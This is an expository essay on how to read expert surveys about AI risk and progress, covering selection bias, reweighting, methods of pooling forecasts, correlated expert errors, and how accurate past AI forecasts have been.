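Only 20 of the 40 invited researchers filled in the form. If none of the other 20 would have agreed, the share agreeing among all 40 is 11/40, or 27.5%. If all of them would have agreed, it is 31/40, or 77.5%. In general, when a fraction r of the invited people answer and a share s of them agree, the share among everyone invited lies between r × s and r × s + (1 − r). (The figures match the earlier bounds on the attendees' average probability only because half the invitees answered and the agreement threshold there was also one half.)

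These bounds require no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, and they don't narrow as the poll grows. They would be the same if 220 of 400 invitees agreed and another 400 didn't respond.

AI surveys get such low response rates that the bounds are almost useless. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about 10%. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Among everyone emailed, the share could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Neither end is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the 90% who did not reply.

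One way to learn what non-respondents think is to press some of them for answers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, then personally emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from two of the groups. Three replied. Two were from the 100 most cited AI authors, and their average date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 47 years before their group's average. The third, from a conference on the philosophy of AI, gave a date nine years before that group's average but 55 years after its median. There was no clear sign that sceptics had stayed away, though three replies can hardly show much. At least one sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, did decline, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

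The other way is to reduce self-selection during recruitment. In the *FAQ* on AI Impacts' large surveys of AI authors, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes writing to every author with a findable address from six publication venues, paying respondents, and inviting them to a survey on "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. In 2023, 15% took part. To see whether worried people had inflated the results, Grace looked only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Grace is defending her own survey, but the check is good, and a workshop could copy it with one extra question. It can't detect selection unrelated to how much people had thought about the subject.

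### Who got the invitation

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between a poll and the population it is supposed to describe:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the share agreeing in the poll minus the share agreeing in the population. Here f is the fraction of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population. When a share p agrees, σ equals √(p(1−p)), which is never more than 0.5. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and agreeing. It is positive if people who agree are more likely to end up in the poll. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any poll in which people answer truthfully. The error therefore includes the effects of chance and non-response, but in a workshop the invitation list may well be the largest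 source.

Suppose a workshop polls 20 people from a field of 2,000 that is evenly split. Then f is 0.01, √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95 and σ is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.05 between agreeing and being polled produces an error of 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 25 percentage points. The workshop would report about 75% agreement.

A correlation of 0.05 between agreeing and attending is substantial when only 20 of 2,000 researchers attend. Fifteen of the 1,000 who agree came to the workshop, against five of the 1,000 who don't, so those who agree were three times as likely to attend. The largest possible correlation here is about 0.1, which would require all 20 attendees to agree. Choosing the attendees by lottery would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction.

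The damage can also be measured by the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. Meng shows that this size is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which here comes to four people. For the 2016 US presidential election, he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey. With a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

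Nobody can calculate ρ from the poll alone, because it has no data on people who didn't take part. Meng could estimate ρ only because the true vote was known after the election. A forecaster with a workshop poll has to assume a value, and it is easier to think about k, how many times as likely researchers who agree were to take part as those who disagree. The odds of agreement in the poll, 11 to 9, are k times the odds in the population, so dividing by k gives the population odds, which can be converted to a share. On the log-odds scale, this means subtracting ln k.

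| How many times as likely people who agree were to attend | Share agreeing among the 2,000 | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 55% | 0 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.09 |

### How much the room matters in AI surveys

Several surveys give an idea of how large k can get. Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. The average probability that human-level machine intelligence would turn out to be an existential catastrophe was 18% and 24% for the conference groups, and 6% and 8% for the Greek association and the most cited authors. The groups hardly differed on timing, with the median year by which respondents gave such machines a 50% chance falling between 2040 and 2050 in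 every group. These opinions are old, but they suggest that a panel that is typical on one question can be far from typical on another.

Field found wide gaps between occupations on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
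| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field's means for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since each mean is a multiple of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Still, differences of one to two points on a five-point scale are hard to attribute to chance alone.

Academics and industry staff, by contrast, answered much alike. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar when it compared the four professional groups on its LEAP panel. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Each group had roughly 70 to 120 people, so the institute could have missed modest differences. Even so, a workshop's mix of professors and engineers probably matters much less than how many of its guests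 work on AI safety.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a public talk and moderated conversation at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares was speaking about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and the audience was not meant to be a representative sample. Among the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who answered both before and after the event, the mean probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5% beforehand. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. Who attended may not explain the whole gap. The Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

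The same audience also rated, on an agreement scale, the statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, both of which used the same wording. If we take these figures at face value, people who agreed were about six times as likely as others to attend using voters as the baseline, and about twenty times as likely using undergraduates. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, so these estimates of k are generous. Still, a large k is unsurprising for people who chose to spend an evening on a book with that title.

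Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

### The dispute over the summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees. The published results cover 59 respondents, whose median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033.

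The LEAP panel is broader, and its estimates are lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 15% chance that by 2100 some catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. It is hard to say how much of the gap between the panels comes from who was polled, because the events differ. Humanity could lose control of its future without mass deaths, and one summit respondent put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

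The organisers had warned that respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention, and that publishing only the answers of people who consented added further bias. Critics thought the problem was more serious. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, pointed them to memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented their answers as what leaders in AI safety think. This critic guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another was less worried about the range of schools than about seniority, and suggested checking whether the strongest critics of the consensus had been invited.

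The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who believe in it, but they disputed the influence of the reading list. They had highlighted some memos at the start, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos did poorly. They also thought it likely that many people had completed the survey before reading much, though they lacked full data.

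The two complaints concern different results. The reading list could have affected answers to the question about priorities, where 43 of 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a cause that several memos promoted. It is less likely to have affected the 25% figure, since these attendees had been thinking about extinction for years. The organisers could check the reading list's effect by comparing answers submitted before and after the memos went up. That wouldn't settle the complaint about invitations, which requires a comparison with people who weren't there.

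### Reweighting, benchmarks and timing

The standard remedy for a lopsided sample is to reweight it. Suppose ten of the invented workshop's attendees are safety researchers, and eight of them agreed, compared with three of the other ten. If safety researchers make up 10% of the 2,000, the reweighted share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30%, or 35%. Applying the threshold model to this share, with the same spread of opinion as before, lowers the range from 34–55% to 20–36%.

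Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Nine-tenths of the weight now rests on ten people, and the Wilson interval for three out of ten is 11% to 60%. The forecaster also needs to know the make-up of the larger group, which nobody knows for AI experts. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,013 experts found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Pew left their answers unweighted because, it explains, there is no definitive source on who AI experts are. In the invented poll, not knowing the make-up of the field is a smaller problem than relying on ten people: the share is 31% if safety researchers are 2% of the field and 40% if they are 20%.

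Müller and Bostrom's results can be reweighted too. The average probability of existential catastrophe over all their respondents was 18%, but 72 of the 170 had been at the AGI conferences. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the average to about 12%. Nearly half of the weight then falls on 26 members of the Greek association, who represent the 250 invited. Weighting can fix the balance between groups but can't correct for who answers within a group. If the academics who accept an invitation to a workshop on automated AI research are the ones who take the idea seriously, counting them more heavily only gives their bias more weight.

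An alternative is to add a benchmark question that a broad survey has already asked in the same words, as Kestin and Soares did with their statement about global priorities. If 50% of the survey's respondents agreed and 75% of the workshop's participants do, the odds of agreement are 1 to 1 in the survey and 3 to 1 in the workshop, so k is 3. Dividing the odds on the main question by 3 lowers its 55% to 29%. This method needs no subgroups or census of the field, but it assumes that the workshop's answers are skewed by the same factor on both questions. That assumption can be badly wrong. Müller and Bostrom's groups, for example, agreed with each other about timing but not about catastrophe. The benchmark should therefore be recent and as close as possible to the main question.

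Organisers can also keep the discussion from affecting the poll simply by handing out the form beforehand. At the Harvard event, the mean rose from 50.5% before the discussion to 56.9% after it, mostly because of people who had known only a little or a moderate amount about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
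| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

Some of the rise may be politeness towards the speaker. Judging by the table, the timing of the poll probably matters little for a room of specialists, and Field's respondents likewise barely changed their minds after reading a short passage on AI risk. The invented workshop polled its attendees at the end, so it would help a forecaster to know how many already knew the arguments well. Even for the Harvard audience, the event's six-point effect was small compared with the 34-point gap between that audience and the AI researchers of 2023.

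All of these corrections require the organisers to publish how they chose people. A useful write-up, which takes only a paragraph for a workshop of 20, would state how many people they invited and on what grounds, how many came and how many answered, whether they polled before or after the talks, and how the answers divide between the main groups.

### When a selected panel is the right one

Sometimes the panel is the whole population of interest. A poll about where the organisations at the summit will put their effort next year needs the views of the people who run them, not of AI researchers at large.

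A forecaster may also want a selected panel because its members know more. She wants a well-calibrated probability, and the average opinion of 2,000 researchers is useful only to the extent that it helps her reach one. If the workshop's organisers picked 20 people because they had seen unpublished results on automated research inside AI companies, adjusting their answers towards those of the rest of the field would defeat the purpose of asking them. The Forecasting Research Institute selects its LEAP experts deliberately and reports how many are professors, economists or employees of leading AI companies, so that readers can judge the choice.

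It is hard to separate what respondents know from what they already believe, because the two often go together. In Field's survey, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests from this kind of pattern that scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the literature. It could equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to read it. The Harvard poll is weak evidence against Field's reading. Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with the probability people gave, but everyone there had chosen to come, so they were a selected group too.

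The forecaster can ask whether the organisers would have invited the same people if they had held the opposite view. If so, the forecaster has grounds to keep the workshop's 34–55%. If the organisers invited people because they already took an intelligence explosion seriously, the reweighted 20–36% is the better guess at what the field thinks, and the forecaster should treat the 20 answers mainly as the views of one school of thought.

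## Combining the answers into one probability

The earlier figures for the invented workshop use two kinds of average. The 58.5% from the first conversion table is the mean of 20 probabilities, while the 34–55% from the threshold model is the median attendee's probability. Getting a single number from a panel requires a pooling rule, and the choice of rule depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging cancels much of the error if they differ because some of them are careless, but it loses some of their knowledge if they differ because each knows something the others don't.

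### Four averages of the same twenty answers

The arithmetic mean of the forecasters' probabilities never has a worse Brier score than the forecasters do on average. If two forecasters give an event 90% and 50% and it happens, they score 0.01 and 0.25, which averages 0.13, while their mean of 70% scores 0.09 (lower is better).

A trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest answers before averaging the rest. The median is the extreme case, because it depends only on the middle of the ranking. Both limit the effect of a single outlying answer, but they also ignore anything the expert who gave it may have known.

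To take the geometric mean of odds, we average the experts' log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. This pooled probability updates correctly on new evidence. Suppose two experts give an event 20% and 80%, and then both learn something that multiplies the odds by four, which moves them to 50% and 94%. The pooled probability rises from 50% to 80%, as it should for one person who started at 50% and learned the same thing, while the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities rises only to 72%.

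The next table applies all four rules to the workshop. It uses the high and low conversion tables from the earlier calculations, which count "agree" as 75% and 45% respectively.

| Pooling rule | High conversion table | Low conversion table |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58.5% | 36.7% |
| Mean without the top two and bottom two answers | 60.6% | 35.6% |
| Median | 75% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 60.4% | 30.8% |

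The median differs from the other results because converted answers can take only five values. The tenth and eleventh people in the ranking both ticked "agree", so the median is whatever number the table gives to "agree". If two of the eight who ticked "agree" had ticked "neither" instead, the median under the high table would fall from 75% to 50%, while the mean would fall by 2.5 points. A median makes sense for probabilities that people state themselves, but not for converted answers.

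The threshold model avoids the jump by spreading the attendees along a smooth normal curve. Because the curve is symmetrical, its median equals its geometric mean of odds, and its arithmetic mean is close to both. With thresholds of 50% and 85%, the arithmetic mean is 53% and the other two are 55%. With thresholds of 30% and 70%, the arithmetic mean is 38% and the other two are 34%.

The geometric mean's weakness is that it is very sensitive to extreme answers. Suppose the two people who strongly disagreed meant 0.1% instead of the 2% in the low table. The arithmetic mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 31% to 25%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero. A forecaster who uses this rule has to choose the value for "strongly disagree" carefully, and that is the value an agreement scale tells us least about.

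### Which average has done best in practice

The best evidence on pooling comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored over four years, with thousands of participants. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much each pooling rule gained from reducing random error, reducing bias and using more information. Thirty days before a question was settled, averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing random error, but worsened it by about 0.02 because the average was more biased and less informed than a typical individual.

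The bias has the same cause as the surprisingly high average for "impossible" in the word studies. Near 0% or 100%, careless answers can stray far in only one direction, so they pull the mean towards 50%. Trimming removed most of this bias, though it made almost no difference for superforecasters. Because nobody can tell beforehand how much to trim, Satopää and colleagues suggest averaging the probabilities' positions on a normal curve, which gives nearly the same result as averaging log-odds. Crowds of 75 were only slightly better than crowds of five under any simple average.

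Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, ran a similar comparison on 899 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

| Rule, with every forecaster weighted equally | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 36%, the share of questions that ended in "yes" | 0.230 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 |
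| Geometric mean of odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 |
| Geometric mean of odds, pushed away from 36% | 0.120 |

The pooling rules rank in the order theory suggests, but their scores differ little. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean's score from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean of odds. These forecasters all entered their own probabilities, so their scores include no conversion error. If a conversion table puts the workshop's probability 20 points too high, the expected score worsens by 0.04, five times the difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds is a sensible default, but time spent on the agreement threshold will improve the estimate more than time spent on the pooling rule.

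### Pushing the result away from 50%

Extremising means moving a pooled probability further from 50%. The usual way is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1.

The average of experts' probabilities can be too close to 50% even when every expert is perfectly calibrated. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An expert who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If a second expert sees a different flip land heads, she should also say 2/3. Their average is 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. If twenty experts each saw a different flip land heads, the average would still be 2/3, but the right answer would be 21/22, or about 95%. If all twenty had seen the same flip, the right answer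 would be 2/3.

In 2014, Jonathan Baron and his colleagues gave this as a reason to extremise, along with the pull towards 50% that careless answers cause. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on the forecasts of more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, and the formula beat several widely used rules. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) proved that, under their model, the average needs extremising more often than not if forecasters hold different amounts of information.

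How far to push the pooled probability away from 50% is harder to settle. Sevilla reports that the best factor in the 2014 data lay between 1.16 and 3.92. Factors in that range could turn a pooled 60% into anything from 62% to 83%. Neyman and Roughgarden derive a factor that approaches 1.73 as the panel grows. It performs best in the worst case, provided that each extra expert adds less information than the one before. Sevilla found that this factor did well on the Metaculus questions, but Neyman told him that the factor should really be estimated from data.

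Extremising a converted poll makes the estimate worse because it stretches the conversion error along with everything else. With a factor of 1.73, the high table's 60% becomes 67% and the low table's 31% becomes 20%, so the gap between them grows from about 30 points to about 48. The threshold model's range widens from 34–55% to 24–58%. The two ends move in opposite directions only because the assumed agreement threshold put them on opposite sides of 50%.

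It is also unclear which probability extremising should push away from. The standard method uses 50%, but Neyman and Roughgarden use the probability that people would give before seeing any evidence, which need not be 50%. On Metaculus, 36% gave the best score, although Sevilla could know that only after the questions had closed. Attendees might have started from 10%, which is reasonable for a dramatic event with a short deadline. In that case, the low table's 31% reflects evidence for the event, and extremising raises it to 55%, whereas the standard method lowers it to 20%.

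There is also less reason to extremise a workshop's pooled probability than a scattered crowd's. When Satopää and colleagues mixed teammates with people who had worked alone, a method that extremises automatically lost to plain averaging once the crowd consisted almost entirely of teammates. When people have shared their evidence, their remaining disagreements are mostly errors, and the method treated some of those errors as private knowledge. The invented attendees had spent a day listening to the same talks. Satopää and colleagues also doubt that forecasters hold much separate information long before an event, which in their data meant two months. Extremising still helped at that distance, but mainly by correcting individual forecasts that were too close to 50%, and nobody knows whether people who tick boxes about 2030 have that bias. The workshop's pooled figure is therefore better left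 as it is.

### Twenty people, about three opinions

The coin that everybody watched is an extreme case of a common problem. AI specialists read the same papers, use the same systems and know one another, so when one of them is wrong, others tend to be wrong in the same direction. The effective number of experts measures what this costs. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published the formula in 1985:

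effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of n such errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number.

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent people is 20/6.7, or about three. Inviting more people barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. At a correlation of 0.1, the 20 attendees would be equivalent to about seven independent people, and at 0.6, to fewer than two.

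Nobody has measured r for AI experts' views on automated research, but the conversion alone can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose the conversion table is typically wrong by 10 points in the same direction for everyone, and each attendee's own error is typically 15 points. The shared error accounts for 100 of the 325 in total variance, so r is 0.31. The average of the 20 answers then has a typical error of about 10.5 points, compared with about 4 points if the errors were independent. Better-informed attendees would reduce only the 15-point individual error, and the 10-point shared error would remain until somebody asked the attendees what they meant by "agree".

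### Averaging words in one's head

Most readers of a poll form an impression from seeing that several experts called an event likely, without calculating anything. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) found in *Combining Probability Forecasts* that people tend to average numerical forecasts but treat verbal forecasts as adding up. Two forecasts of 60% leave them at about 60%, while two forecasts of "likely" can make them think "very likely". In one of the studies, about a stock price, more than 29% of those who read "rather likely" twice gave a more extreme forecast, compared with just over 10% of those who read numbers (Chicago Booth, *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*).

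The direction of the shift seems to depend on the phrase, not on the probability it conveys. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, gave 597 people one analyst's forecast and then an identical one from a second analyst. Participants took "a chance" to mean about 42%, yet the second forecast raised their rating of the stock's prospects from 5.9 to 6.8 on a ten-point scale. They took "not completely certain" to mean about 52%, but the second forecast lowered their rating from 5.5 to 5.0. Repeating a numerical forecast had a smaller effect, which was upward even for 30–40%. Readers may therefore take a workshop consensus that something is "possible" to mean that it is probable.

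Becoming surer after a second forecast is sometimes correct, as the coin showed, and people have some sense of when. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl asked 241 people about the chances of tennis doubles teams after they heard from two scouts who agreed. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different player. Participants moved further towards certainty when the scouts had watched different players, by 0.38 points on a nine-point scale against 0.22. Whether the forecasts were in words or numbers mattered more, with an average shift of 0.45 points for words and 0.15 for numbers. A second experiment, in which the scouts' forecasts differed slightly, found the same two effects.

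People also did explicit arithmetic more accurately with single numbers than with words in four experiments reported in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021). Participants, who included intelligence analysts, averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" were no better than words. A forecaster should therefore assign one number to each answer before combining them, and show the uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation with other numbers.

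### Giving the better forecasters more weight

All the averages so far count every attendee equally. If organisers know who forecasts well, they can in principle do better by giving those people more weight. Satopää and colleagues describe a mild form of weighting based on each person's past Brier score. They subtract the score from 1 to get an accuracy, and give newcomers 0.75, the accuracy of someone who always answers 50%. If an attendee with an accuracy of 0.9 says 80% and a newcomer says 40%, weighting them in proportion to accuracy moves their average only from 60% to 62%.

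Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a much stricter method for fields such as nuclear safety. Experts first answer test questions about quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity they give a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The organisers then score each expert on how well the true values fit those percentages and on how narrow the ranges are, since very wide ranges would nearly always contain the truth. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose percentages fit too badly get no weight.

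Cooke's method usually beats equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but that is an easy test. Clemen objected in 2008 that the advantage was unclear when he scored the weights on other questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with 33 newer studies. They set the weights on most of the test questions and scored them on the rest, and Cooke's method beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33. The later evidence is stronger, though Cooke was testing a method he invented.

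It would be hard to find test questions for the workshop that resemble the real one. Organisers could ask attendees to predict benchmark scores or computing costs a few months ahead. A good record on those questions would show that an attendee follows the field and knows how unsure to be, but it's unclear whether it would also show insight into 2030. Weighting attendees by their records also wouldn't help convert their answers into probabilities, since a skilled forecaster's "agree" is as ambiguous as anyone else's.

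### Asking people to predict the vote

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that needs no test questions and suits a room of people who each fill in a single form. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more support than people predicted, even if most people voted against it.

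Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is large and famous, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. Suppose that 60% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know these two figures, but not the answer, will predict a yes vote between them. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than predicted, so the method chooses "no".

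No formula that uses only people's votes and their own probabilities, including all the averages above, can always find the answer that the group's evidence supports. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions, on each of which two-thirds of people vote yes. Yes voters are as confident on one question as on the other, and so are no voters, but the right answer to one is yes and to the other no.

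In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predicted votes were close to an even split and so could rarely overturn the majority.

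At the invented workshop, suppose the eleven who agreed predict on average that 70% of the room will agree, and the other nine predict 50%. The average prediction is (11 × 70 + 9 × 50)/20, or 61%. Only 55% agreed, so the surprisingly popular answer is "not agree". Had the nine predicted 35%, the average would have been 54%, and the surprisingly popular answer would have been "agree". That result would have rested on a margin of about one percentage point, when a single vote changes the share who agree by five.

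The method also produces a verdict rather than a probability. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking whether a future event is more likely than not, given current evidence. Even a correct verdict would then show only whether the probability is above or below 50%. A verdict on the workshop's original statement would be less informative, since attendees may agree with it when they think its probability is only 30%. The method can do no better than the evidence its respondents have. Some people answering the state capital questions knew the answer, but nobody knows yet whether AI will do all AI research by 2030. The closest equivalent would be a few company employees who have seen unpublished results and expect the other attendees to be less informed.

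The method also assumes that attendees predict the votes of the people present, which can fail when the panel is selected. Organisers may invite mostly people who take the idea seriously, while attendees think of the wider field and predict that 40% will agree. "Agree" will then get a larger share of the vote than predicted because of who was invited. The form should therefore ask for the percentage of people "in this room". Organisers should also not announce a winner if changing one or two votes would reverse the result.

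## How accurate directly stated probabilities about AI have been

A forecaster with a converted figure for the workshop, such as 34–55%, will want to compare it with probabilities that experts gave directly. Those can be far off, even though nobody has to guess what "agree" meant. Many forecasts about AI have now reached their deadlines, so we can check how far off they were and in which direction.

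### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants 172 questions in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those 38, which covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about AI results on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability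 each group gave to the actual results.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts of events that happened, the experts' figures have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

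The four results are weaker evidence than they look because they all largely depended on AI improving faster than people expected. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of four tightly linked events will see all four happen about one time in ten. This also weakens the comparison between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results were independent. If they amount to a single event, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1.

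The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

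Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the institute still found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

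Participants' accuracy on short-run questions was barely correlated with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was significant. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. The result is stronger evidence against a strong link than against a weak one, because a score on 38 questions depends a good deal on luck, which pushes any measured correlation towards zero. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2, which the institute would probably have noticed among 169 people, but a true correlation of 0.1 would appear as 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

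### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A second test comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results. The respondents were as unrepresentative as the guests at the existential security summit. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

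| Benchmark | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

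If a panel's medians are well calibrated, results should land above them about half the time. Here four of five did, two of them only slightly. This is a much better record than the tournament's, but the deadline was only a year away, and OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey. Forecasters who had heard that news were predicting a much smaller jump.

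The forecasters did less well when they had to give probabilities. OpenAI rates its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for the three answers is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI had dropped the category.

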